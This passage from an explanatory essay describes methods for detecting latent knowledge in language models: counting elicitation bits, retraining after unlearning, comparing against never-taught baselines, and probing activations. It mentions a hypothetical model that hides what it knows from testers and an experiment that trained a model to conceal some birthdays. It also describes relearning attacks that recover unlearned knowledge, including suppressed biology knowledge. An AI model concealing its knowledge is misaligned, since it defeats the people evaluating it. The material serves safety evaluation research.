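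All these lengths are upper limits, because a shorter program may exist and there is no general method for finding the shortest one. C(T_δ) is even harder to estimate, because it requires finding the shortest program that works without a pre-trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore could not calculate how much information a model contains about a task, and measured only how much they had to add to it.

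### Changing a handful of parameters

A tester can also limit how much training can store in a model. Donoway and colleagues' *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) did this by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 40% to 80%, recovering half the gap would bring it to 60%. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny part of a model with billions. The share recovered followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

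One hundred 16-bit parameters can store at most 200 bytes. They could hardly contain a new body of knowledge, but they could change how the model uses the knowledge it already has.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained 13 parameters (26 bytes) to adjust weights throughout a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They rewarded correct answers, and the model's score on school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Larger models needed smaller changes to get close to their best performance.

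The 26 bytes limit only how much the update can store. Finding it took three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, so the model received a reward or no reward for about 90,000 answers. Qwen needed fewer parameters than Llama to reach each level of performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, some of the gain may have come from familiarity with this type of problem rather than from a general ability to reason.

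When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 parameters on worked solutions, the model scored only 83%. They suggest that a worked solution contains many details, such as its wording, that don't affect whether the answer is right, and that training pushes the model to store them all. A reward indicates only whether the answer was correct. The number of trained parameters a model seems to need therefore depends on how the tester trains it and on what it already knows.

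### Whether a number of bits can mark the boundary

One objection to all these measures is that no number of bits separates finding an ability from teaching it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this and report the whole range of program lengths and scores, because they found no principled way to choose one of each as the limit of "superficial" adaptation. Donoway and colleagues found that training a small set of extra parameters typically started to fall behind full fine-tuning at around 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for existing abilities, and above 1 bit per parameter for new ones. But they describe these thresholds as observations that still lack a theoretical explanation.

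A fixed limit would also misclassify easy cases. Teaching a model to end every answer with the word "please" takes very little information, even if it has never done so. Bringing out a complicated ability that the model already has might take many examples if it first has to learn an unfamiliar format. Researchers therefore have to compare the number of bits used with the number a model without the ability would need to learn the task.

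For a single fact, a tester learns almost nothing more from counting bits than from asking the question. If an untaught model considers 100 years equally likely, encoding the correct founding year takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. With a model that gives the correct year a probability of 31%, it takes 1.7 bits, but the tester could have read that probability directly from the model's output. A model that conceals what it knows might give the correct year a probability of 0.1%. Encoding the year would then take about 10 bits, so the model would appear to know less than the untaught one.

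The objection has less force when a tester compares two models on the same task, with the same examples and training method. Suppose a baseline that was never taught the task needs 1,000 examples to reach a score that the tested model reaches with ten. Neither number is a natural limit, but if the models are otherwise similar, the obvious explanation for the difference is that the tested model already had some knowledge of the task. Testers can use the same comparison when retraining a model after unlearning, to check whether an old answer survived.

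Sometimes a model has only part of what it needs. In Donoway and colleagues' multiplication experiment, models trained earlier in another notation needed less information to learn the new task, but still needed some. They could already multiply but had to learn how the new task expressed multiplication. A tester would describe this more accurately as finding one ability and teaching another than as only finding or only teaching.

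## Testing by retraining: how fast lost answers return

People who have forgotten something usually learn it faster the second time. Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this effect in *Memory* (1885), with himself as the only subject. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He called the reduction in effort savings:

savings = (time to learn − time to relearn) / time to learn

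If a list takes 20 minutes to learn the first time and 15 minutes the second, the savings are 25%. Ebbinghaus saved about 58% after 20 minutes and still saved about 21% after a month, although he could no longer recite the lists. Thomas Nelson's "Detecting Small Amounts of Information in Memory" (1978) reported savings even for items that people did not recognise. Animals that have lost a conditioned response also commonly reacquire it faster than they first learned it, as *Stimulus-to-Stimulus Learning in RNNs with Cortical Inductive Biases* (2024) notes.

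A tester can look for savings in a neural network by retraining it and measuring how quickly a lost answer returns. Ebbinghaus could compare his relearning time with the time he first took to learn each list, but a tester rarely knows how much training a language model first needed to learn when the WHO was founded, so the tester needs another baseline.

### Why some lost associations return without retraining

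In "Learning and Relearning in Boltzmann Machines" (1986), Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski taught a small network to link 20 written words to their meanings, then damaged its weights. When they retrained it on 18 of the words, its performance on the other two also improved. Hinton and David Plaut found the same effect without damaging the weights in "Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories" (1987). They taught a network one set of random associations and then a second set, which interfered with the first. Retraining on part of the first set also improved the network's performance on the rest.

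James Stone and Peter Jupp called this effect free-lunch learning and proved in 2007 that it follows from storing associations across shared weights. A simple example is a linear network with two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and the output *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. For each association between an input and an output, the pairs of weights that give the right output form a straight line. After the network learns two associations, its weights are at the point where the two lines cross.

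Forgetting moves the weights away from the crossing point. Retraining on the first association then moves them to the nearest point on the first line. By Pythagoras's theorem, this brings them closer to the crossing point, so the error on the second association usually shrinks too. If forgetting is equally likely to move the weights in any direction, the average squared error on the second association falls by a fraction cos² *φ*, where *φ* is the angle between the two inputs. This average falls by 25% at 60 degrees and does not fall at 90 degrees.

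In larger networks, retraining on some associations also reduces error on the others because many small overlaps between inputs add up. With 100 weights and random inputs, retraining on 40 associations would remove about 40% of the average squared error on the rest.

The effect depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp's "Falling towards Forgetfulness" (2008) proved that the effect reverses if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero. If the correct outputs in the two-weight example are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, retraining on the first association after such shrinkage would increase the average error on the second by 25%. A failure to recover held-out answers is therefore weak evidence of erasure unless the tester knows something about how the model lost them. Language models are not linear and unlearning does not move their weights at random, so these proofs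 show how the effect can arise but do not predict its size there.

### What unlearning does to a model

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, a forget set containing what the model should lose and a retain set representing everything it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to make the next token of a text in the forget set less probable, the opposite of ordinary training. If the forget set includes text about the founding of the WHO, the model becomes less likely to continue a sentence about it with "1948".

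Gradient ascent alone can easily damage the rest of the model. A common variant, gradient difference, therefore minimises a combined loss:

loss = −loss on the forget set + *α* × loss on the retain set

A larger *α* protects the retained knowledge more strongly. Another method trains the model on incorrect answers, such as 1949.

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that text on the unwanted subject produces disturbed activations in some layers, while other text produces the same activations as before. The later layers then receive little they can use to answer questions on that subject.

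None of these methods finds the stored year and deletes it. In a simplified setting, *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that gradient ascent can bring a model close to one that never saw the data, but only after nearly as much optimisation as training from scratch. Developers use unlearning to avoid that much computation, so they usually stop much earlier.

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model when lost answers return. They estimated how strongly each neuron pushed the model towards or away from the unwanted answer. After unlearning, most of the neurons that had pushed towards the answer still did, but others had begun to push away from it. If further training weakens that push away, the answer can return.

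### Why speed alone is ambiguous

Suppose that after unlearning, a model takes 20 training steps to give the answer 1948 again. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether 20 is a small number. Deeb and Roger identify this as the main problem with relearning speed.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, used five pictures per class to restore a class that an image classifier had unlearned. Some unlearned classifiers recovered almost completely. But classifiers that had never been trained on the class reached 58.7% accuracy on it by the same method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 44.6% on a similar set with 100 classes. Training on other pictures had given them features that also suited the new class. A tester who saw only the 58.7% might have concluded that the class had survived unlearning.

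Some models also learn faster in general. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, argue that current test scores do not determine how a model will respond to more training. They gave models four short, standard training episodes and used the results to predict the effects of other training. In three model families, this reduced the squared prediction error by 39.4% compared with using the models' scores alone. A tester could similarly measure how fast each model learns unrelated new facts and account for this when comparing how fast they relearn old ones.

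Slow relearning is also hard to interpret. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that some of the changes unlearning makes to a model's internal representations are much easier to reverse than others. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on where in the representations those changes occur. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes slow relearning the goal of unlearning. If a developer has trained a model to relearn slowly, the delay may reflect that training more than any loss of information.

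### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger avoid these problems by never training the model on the answers they test. They apply unlearning to a set of independent facts, retrain the model on one part, *T*, and test it on the rest, *V*. They can retrain for much longer than in a speed test because training on *T* does not teach the answers in *V*.

Complete removal would leave zero mutual information between the weights and the correct answers. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on *V* to estimate how close a model comes to that. High accuracy means the weights contain information about the answers. Accuracy near chance suggests they contain little, but a better retraining method might still find some.

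Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, and built four sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Question set | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped so that the groups share little information | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Technical questions from a safety benchmark, without near-duplicates or tests of skill | Pretraining |
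| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Fine-tuning by the researchers |

They divided the facts to be unlearned into five parts of 157 questions each, retrained on four parts and tested on the fifth. They unlearned the facts using ordinary sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that a model could not pass merely because it had lost one format. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers. The main comparison used versions that lost no more than 5% of their original accuracy on the retain set.

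On the three sets that the model had learned in pretraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Retraining still recovered accuracy when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%. The need to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why the facts survived.

The measured recovery depends on whether the tester corrects for guessing. Suppose the unlearned model gets 60% of four-option questions right after retraining and the original model gets 68%. Dividing 60 by 68 gives a recovery of 88%. But guessing alone would get 25%, and subtracting that from both scores first gives 35/43, or 81%.

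Accuracy can also be converted into a minimum amount of information. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two bits. A result from information theory called Fano's inequality implies that a model with accuracy *a* has at least this many bits per question:

2 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) − (1 − *a*) log₂ 3

| Measure | Unlearned model | Original model | Share recovered |
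|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.68 | 88% |
| Accuracy above chance | 0.35 | 0.43 | 81% |
| Minimum information per question | 0.40 bits | 0.59 bits | 67% |

The last percentage is rough because it compares two lower limits. All three measures still lead to the conclusion that most of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two choices of *V*, for a total of 314 questions, so each accuracy has a sampling margin of error of up to about 5.5 percentage points.

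For the birthdays, RMU again left most of the accuracy recoverable, but the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on incorrect answers. Guessing could account for much of that. If the original model scored 90%, a model that scored 25% by guessing would have a recovery rate of 25/90, or 28%. These two methods may therefore have removed nearly all the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are stored more superficially than facts learned in pretraining, so a test on invented facts may make an unlearning method look better than it is.

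Small flaws in the questions can also change the outcome. An early version of the birthday set accidentally included a few names twice, with different years. With that version, retraining recovered the birthdays after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of the birthdays for those two methods.

They also used the birthdays to check that the facts were independent. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays and retrained it on *T*. Its best score on *V* was 31.2%. A model guessing on 157 questions would do that well about one time in 20, and this was the best of several results, so the score gives little reason to think that *T* contained hints about *V*.

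Deeb and Roger checked whether the test could detect knowledge they knew was present by putting birthdays into one half of a model's layers and applying unlearning only to the other half. They also tried to make the model hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The test also worked against a technique meant to make fine-tuning harder, after the researchers tried a wide range of training settings.

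The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a separate way, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. The test also requires facts that are independent of one another, which rules out using it for most skills.

### Which training text brings answers back

Answers can return even when the retraining text does not contain them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used TOFU, a public set of questions about invented authors. One of these authors wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After unlearning, a model asked for the second title answered "Tensor Law". The researchers then retrained it on questions that mentioned only the first book, and it again answered *Le Petit Sultan*, a title nobody could guess from the first one.

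Another experiment applied unlearning to a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves' rights, the model answered "Emily". After retraining on excerpts that never named Hermione Granger, it gave her name. In both experiments, retraining recovered more than 70% of the missing names after light unlearning, but fewer after heavier unlearning. Longer retraining did not always help; with the invented authors, success declined after 40 steps, so a tester who checks only at the end could miss an earlier recovery.

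Hu and colleagues attribute these results to links between the retraining text and the missing answer, much as one memory may bring back another. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on comparing retraining texts that shared the forgotten material's topic with texts that shared its sentence structure. Structure mattered more. If so, retraining may mainly undo a learned tendency to answer badly after sentences of a certain form. The answers must still have been in the weights, but their return would then be weak evidence of which facts the model connects with one another.

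Yang and colleagues retrained models on 10% of a set of forgotten facts about celebrities, then tested them on other questions from the set that they had been getting wrong. A Llama model recovered 68% of the answers when gradient ascent had been used to remove the facts, 53% with RMU, and only 18% with NPO. Retraining the Llama models on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities recovered between 13% and 33%. The researchers treated an accuracy of about a third as chance level, so these lower figures are weak evidence that the facts survived, but the 68% is much harder to explain by guessing.

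*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method alongside earlier ones and found that none withstood fine-tuning meant to reverse the unlearning.

### Comparisons with models that were never taught

Three studies from 2026 used comparison models that had never seen the forgotten material. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, studied image classifiers. They adjusted only a classifier's final layer, using artificial activations instead of pictures of the missing class, then measured how well it recognised real pictures of that class. On CIFAR-10, the average results for three of the models were:

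| Classifier | Accuracy on the missing class before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the class | 0% | 32.7% |
| Unlearned it by a method called SCRUB | 0% | 33.2% |
| Unlearned it by a method called Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |

Bad Teacher clearly left some knowledge in the model. SCRUB's 33.2% recovery is substantial, but no higher than that of the never-taught model in the first row. Dehghani and colleagues therefore say that high recovery is not evidence of leftover knowledge when a never-taught model recovers just as much.

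In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) built such a baseline for language models. They taught models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep, then trained comparison models on the same text without the facts to forget. They repeated this for 45 combinations of model and random starting conditions, and tested 820 unlearned versions in all.

Many unlearned models matched the comparison model, which was never taught the facts, on the wordings used in training but still retained the facts in other wordings. Among models that seemed adequate on the training wordings, the average gap on new wordings was 2.82 nats, a unit of log-probability. A gap of that size means the unlearned model gives the supposedly forgotten text about 17 times the probability that the comparison model does.

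The study also found that the comparison model varies between training runs, even on the same text. In a tenth of cases, two versions differed on a fact by more than 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A tester who trains only one never-taught model may mistake this variation for surviving knowledge, so it is better to train several.

Yang and Yeung also tried a set of fixed limits, one of which applied to how far the model differed from the original after it was taught the forgotten facts again. Models that had never been taught the facts met all the limits in only one of the 45 cases. Since these models had nothing to forget, failing to meet all the limits does not show that unlearning has failed.

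In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to read directly. Each network learned to report whether any of several combinations of inputs was present. The researchers made each network forget one combination, then counted how many passes through the retraining data it needed to detect that combination again in 80% of cases.

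They used gradient ascent, task-vector unlearning and distillation. Task-vector unlearning measures how extra training on a combination changes the weights, then makes the opposite change. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one using only data without the unwanted combination, so the new network is close to a baseline that was never taught the combination.

| Method | Passes needed when retraining on the lost combination | Runs in which retraining only on other combinations restored it |
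|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | 0% |

If we count the distilled network's 17 passes as the time for first learning, Ebbinghaus's formula gives savings of 59% after gradient ascent and 41% after task-vector unlearning. The result in the last column resembles free-lunch learning, because the lost combination returned even though it was not in the retraining data.

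Kodama and colleagues then compared the direction in which retraining moved the weights with the line between the weights before and after unlearning. After task-vector unlearning, on average at least 91% of the length of the movement lay along that line. For a combination of four inputs, a random movement would average about 42%. The measure does not distinguish moving back from moving further away, but since the lost combinations returned, retraining almost certainly moved the weights back toward their values before unlearning. We don't yet know how far this holds for language models, whose weights are much harder to interpret.

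### Models trained on filtered data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, one on the full data and others on versions filtered to remove text about a sensitive area of biology. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

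The researchers measured knowledge with public questions that stand in for more sensitive material. They first had to remove many questions that a model could answer from clues in the options, because always choosing the longest option would have scored 46% on the original set. The filtered models scored at about chance on a version without visible options, but somewhat better than chance on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because related biology remained in the training data. The filtered models are therefore a close but imperfect baseline for a model that was never taught the material.

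O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on text about the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, far more than most earlier studies of retraining used but only about 1/1,800 of the original training. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as well as models that had received safeguards after pretraining. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles also quickly undid those later safeguards, but it did not improve the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. One would expect this contrast if the later safeguards had concealed knowledge that the filtered models never acquired.

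The filtered models lacked facts about the subject but could still answer when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues caution that they studied only one subject and one size of model, and that a different way of retraining might recover more.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) later made a similar comparison with medical text, using models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It measured how much retraining each model needed to match a model trained on all the data. At the largest size, a model trained without the individual medical tokens needed 13 times as many retraining tokens as a model unlearned with RMU. A model trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. These results support the ranking in *Deep Ignorance*, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the filter.

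*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the idea that missing information alone explains the gap. It proves that complete filtering makes the weights independent of the excluded data but does not determine how fast the model will later learn from such data. In experiments on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the researchers also reversed a ranking by retraining speed without removing any data or changing the models' outputs. They limit this conclusion to their own runs and training budget, but it shows that a difference in speed does not directly measure a difference in knowledge.

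A model can even learn a subject more slowly than one that was never taught it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined data filtering with training that suppressed medical knowledge throughout pretraining. To predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as many retraining tokens as a model made with filtering alone. The suppressed model can't know less than nothing about the excluded text, so its slowness must come from resistance to learning.

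### Knowledge or readiness to learn

Quick relearning may mean only that a model is ready to learn, which is why Robert Audi's distinction between holding a belief and being disposed to form one matters. Suppose unlearning has erased the year the WHO was founded but left the model with a detailed picture of the organisation and its history. The model might then learn the year faster than a model that was never taught it, even though no trace of the year remained. If researchers compared it with a model that knows nothing about the WHO, they would mistake this advantage for memory. Excess description length could express the advantage in bits but would not reveal its source.

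A tester can distinguish retained answers from general familiarity by retraining copies of the model on false answers as well as true ones. Suppose a never-taught model needs an average of 40 steps to learn a founding year, whether the year is true or false, while the unlearned model needs 30 steps for false years and 12 for true ones. General familiarity with the organisations could explain why the unlearned model learns even false years faster than the never-taught model, but not why it learns true years 18 steps faster than false ones, since the wording and the organisations are the same. The weights must still favour the true years. The tester has to choose false years that are as plausible as the true ones, and the never-taught model's equal speed on both confirms that they are.

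Deeb and Roger's design gives stronger evidence that a model still knows facts, because the retraining text never contains the answers being tested. When a model recovers years that were left out of retraining, and a model that was never taught them cannot produce them after the same training, readiness to learn can't fully explain the recovery. Some of the models tested had undergone the unlearning method RMU, and a probe can recover little from their activations.

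That design does not work for most skills, so the tester has to compare the model with a baseline, and even a large difference in relearning speed does not show what survived. Suppose an unlearned model regains multiplication in 50 examples, while a similar model that was never taught it needs 5,000. The unlearned model may have kept the whole procedure with its output blocked, or it may have kept only addition, place value and the multiplication table, and rebuilt the procedure from them.

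## Testing with probes that read internal activity

Unlike retraining, a probe only reads the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. It may also detect information that the model's answers do not show, which makes it an obvious tool for finding latent knowledge, although it is less clear what a successful probe proves.

### How to train and test a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements about founding years from false ones. The tester writes one true and one false statement about each of 400 organisations, such as "The WHO was founded in 1948" and "The WHO was founded in 1949", and runs all 800 through the model. The tester must then choose which tokens' activation vectors to use. Many testers use only the last token's vector, because the model has not processed the whole statement before then. Others average the vectors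 of all the tokens.

The usual probe is a linear classifier. It multiplies each value in the activation vector *h* by a number, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability that the statement is true:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

If the vector had only two values, 2 and 1, and training had produced *w* = (1.5, −1) and *b* = −0.5, the total would be 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Training adjusts *w* and *b* but leaves the model unchanged. An even simpler probe sets *w* to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

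The tester usually trains one probe for each layer on one set of facts, picks the best layer using a second set, and scores that layer's probe on a third. Picking the layer on the final test set would inflate the score. If 32 probes were guessing independently, the best would still get about 60 of 100 true-or-false statements right.

Both statements about the WHO must go into the same set. If the true one were in the training set and the false one in the test set, the probe could learn the right year from the first and use it to reject the second.

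### Why decoding is weak evidence

If a probe succeeds on unseen facts, the information can be decoded from the activations. This is weak evidence that the network knows the facts, partly because the probe may have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. Testing on independent facts rules out memorising, but the probe could still learn a pattern in the statements, for example that the false year is usually the later one.

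The activations can also carry whatever was in the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. BERT almost certainly gives different sentences different activations, so one could in principle recover a sentence from its activations. There is also a theorem, called the data-processing inequality, that no computation on a sentence can add information about its grammar.

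Someone who knew all of history could read "The WHO was founded in 1948" and say whether it is true. An ideal probe could therefore do the same using the activations of a network with random weights that had learned nothing, as long as those activations preserved the sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that there is "no difference" between learning a task and finding it in the activations, and that researchers should always use the best probe they can build. They also say the field needs a formal account of how *easy* information is to extract.

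### Information that a given reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives such an account, using the example of intercepted messages in code. In the ordinary mathematical sense, the messages contain full information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power would break the code. But nobody with a normal computer can use that information until someone decrypts the messages.

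Their measure depends on a class of readers *V*, such as all linear classifiers. Let *H_V*(*Y*) be the fewest bits per label that any reader in the class needs, on average, to encode the labels *Y* without seeing anything else, and *H_V*(*Y* | *X*) the fewest it needs after seeing *X*. The usable information is the difference:

*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

Suppose half of the tester's statements are true, so encoding each label takes one bit without further information. A linear classifier given only which words a statement contains reduces this to 0.98 bits, and a linear probe on the activations reduces it to 0.40. The words therefore provide 0.02 bits of usable information and the activations provide 0.60. The model's computation has made the truth of the statements much easier to read, which ordinary mutual information can't measure.

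Widening the class of readers never increases the number of bits needed, and with no limit on the readers the measure becomes ordinary mutual information. This explains much of the disagreement about how powerful a probe should be. A powerful probe gives a better estimate of what the activations contain, while a simple one shows what is easy to read from them. For testing what a model knows, the simple probe is usually more informative, because a perfect historian could already work out the answer from the model's input alone. But the choice of linear readers is a convention, and the model's own later layers may use more or less information than a linear probe can.

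### Controls for the probe's own learning

Hewitt and Liang used a control task to test how much a probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

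| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the largest could memorise almost anything. Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because individual words are easier to identify there.

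*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot encode random labels. Its method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it look like the least selective method, although its other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations identify the word, and the word determines the random label, so a probe's success on the control task comes partly from information in the activations.

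A control is most useful when it matches the shortcut the tester is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed internal states from different points in a model's written reasoning. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

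As a control for probes of factual knowledge, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the labels ten times and averaged the results. If the test facts are independent, this control mainly catches mistakes in the set-up. A classifier that sees only the wording of the statements is a more demanding baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) built such classifiers for a well-known collection of true and false statements and found that they scored close to chance on most of it, so wording alone can't explain why probes do well there.

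Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, score a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels, measured by prequential coding, instead of by its accuracy. This score reflects both how accurate the probe becomes and how many examples it needs. On ELMo's first layer, a probe scored 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on random ones, but the real labels took 96 kilobits to transmit and the random ones took 515. For about 950,000 words, that is roughly 0.10 bits per word for the real labels and 0.54 for the random ones.

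In the layer below, accuracy was misleading. The probe scored higher on the random labels than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, although the random labels took nearly twice as many bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the random labels never took fewer bits than the real ones. The number of bits also distinguished ELMo from a version with mostly random weights. On a similar task, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the mostly random one, but the labels took 192 and 294 kilobits respectively.

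### Comparing what a probe reads with what a model says

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe in *Inside-Out* to test whether language models hold more facts than they express. They define knowledge of a question by how well a score ranks its possible answers. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one, and *K* is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in six of them, *K* is 0.75.

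The definition applies to any way of scoring answers, so it can compare what a model expresses with what a probe reads. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is harder than it looks, because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The correct answers were "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the wrong ones were "BMW", "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". Gemma-2-9B gave these results:

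| How the answers were scored | Pairs ranked rightly | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model produces the answer | 3 of 8 | 0.375 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked | 5 of 8 | 0.625 |
| Probe | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected every answer. *K* is still 1 because it depends only on the order of the answers' scores.

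Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. They chose questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author, because these are hard to guess and usually have one answer. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model and used another language model to judge which were correct. They also added the reference answer when the model had not produced it, which happened for 64% of the questions.

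The probe was a linear classifier that read the model's activations after the model had processed a question and a proposed answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, with one right and one wrong answer for each. If they had also used questions that the model got wrong, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer, rather than which answer was right. They also removed training questions that could have revealed a test answer. For example, nobody named in a training question about marriage could be the answer to a test question about marriage.

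In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe's *K* was significantly higher than that of the best score based on the model's outputs. The average gap was 40% in relative terms (a rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example), and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Asking the model whether an answer was correct always worked better than using the probability that it would produce the answer, and this accounts for Llama's small gap.

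On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On about one in six of these, or 9% of all the questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong one. If a question had 50 different wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first only 2% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The 9% figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%.

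If a model fails a question on all of 1,000 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that question is below 0.3%, but we can infer little from this limit about what the model would recognise.

The probe was less useful for improving the models' answers. The models were right 21.2% of the time when they chose the most probable token at each step, and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 sampled answers. Adding the reference answer to the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

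### Whether the knowledge is in the model or the probe

The probe in *Inside-Out* has only a few thousand adjustable numbers, and its training data did not include the test facts, so it can hardly contain the information that Volvo Buses makes the B58. That information has to come from the model's weights or from the text of the question and answer.

The probe could be relying on the wording of the question and answers. The word "Volvo" in the question about the B58 is a strong hint. The reference answers also come from a public database, so their form may differ from that of answers sampled from the model. A probe that gives tidy names higher scores could rank a reference answer first without using any knowledge of buses. A tester could check this by including wrong answers from the same database. A never-taught baseline would also help, since the same probing method should fail on a model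 that was never trained on the facts.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the usual set-up, where models generate the answers, a baseline using ten surface features of the answer did as well as probes or better on new material. The study also built a task with exact labels and compared probes with the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". That difference alone ranked valid items above invalid ones with an AUROC between 0.887 and 0.980. A trained probe added 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and only 0.008 for one with eight billion.

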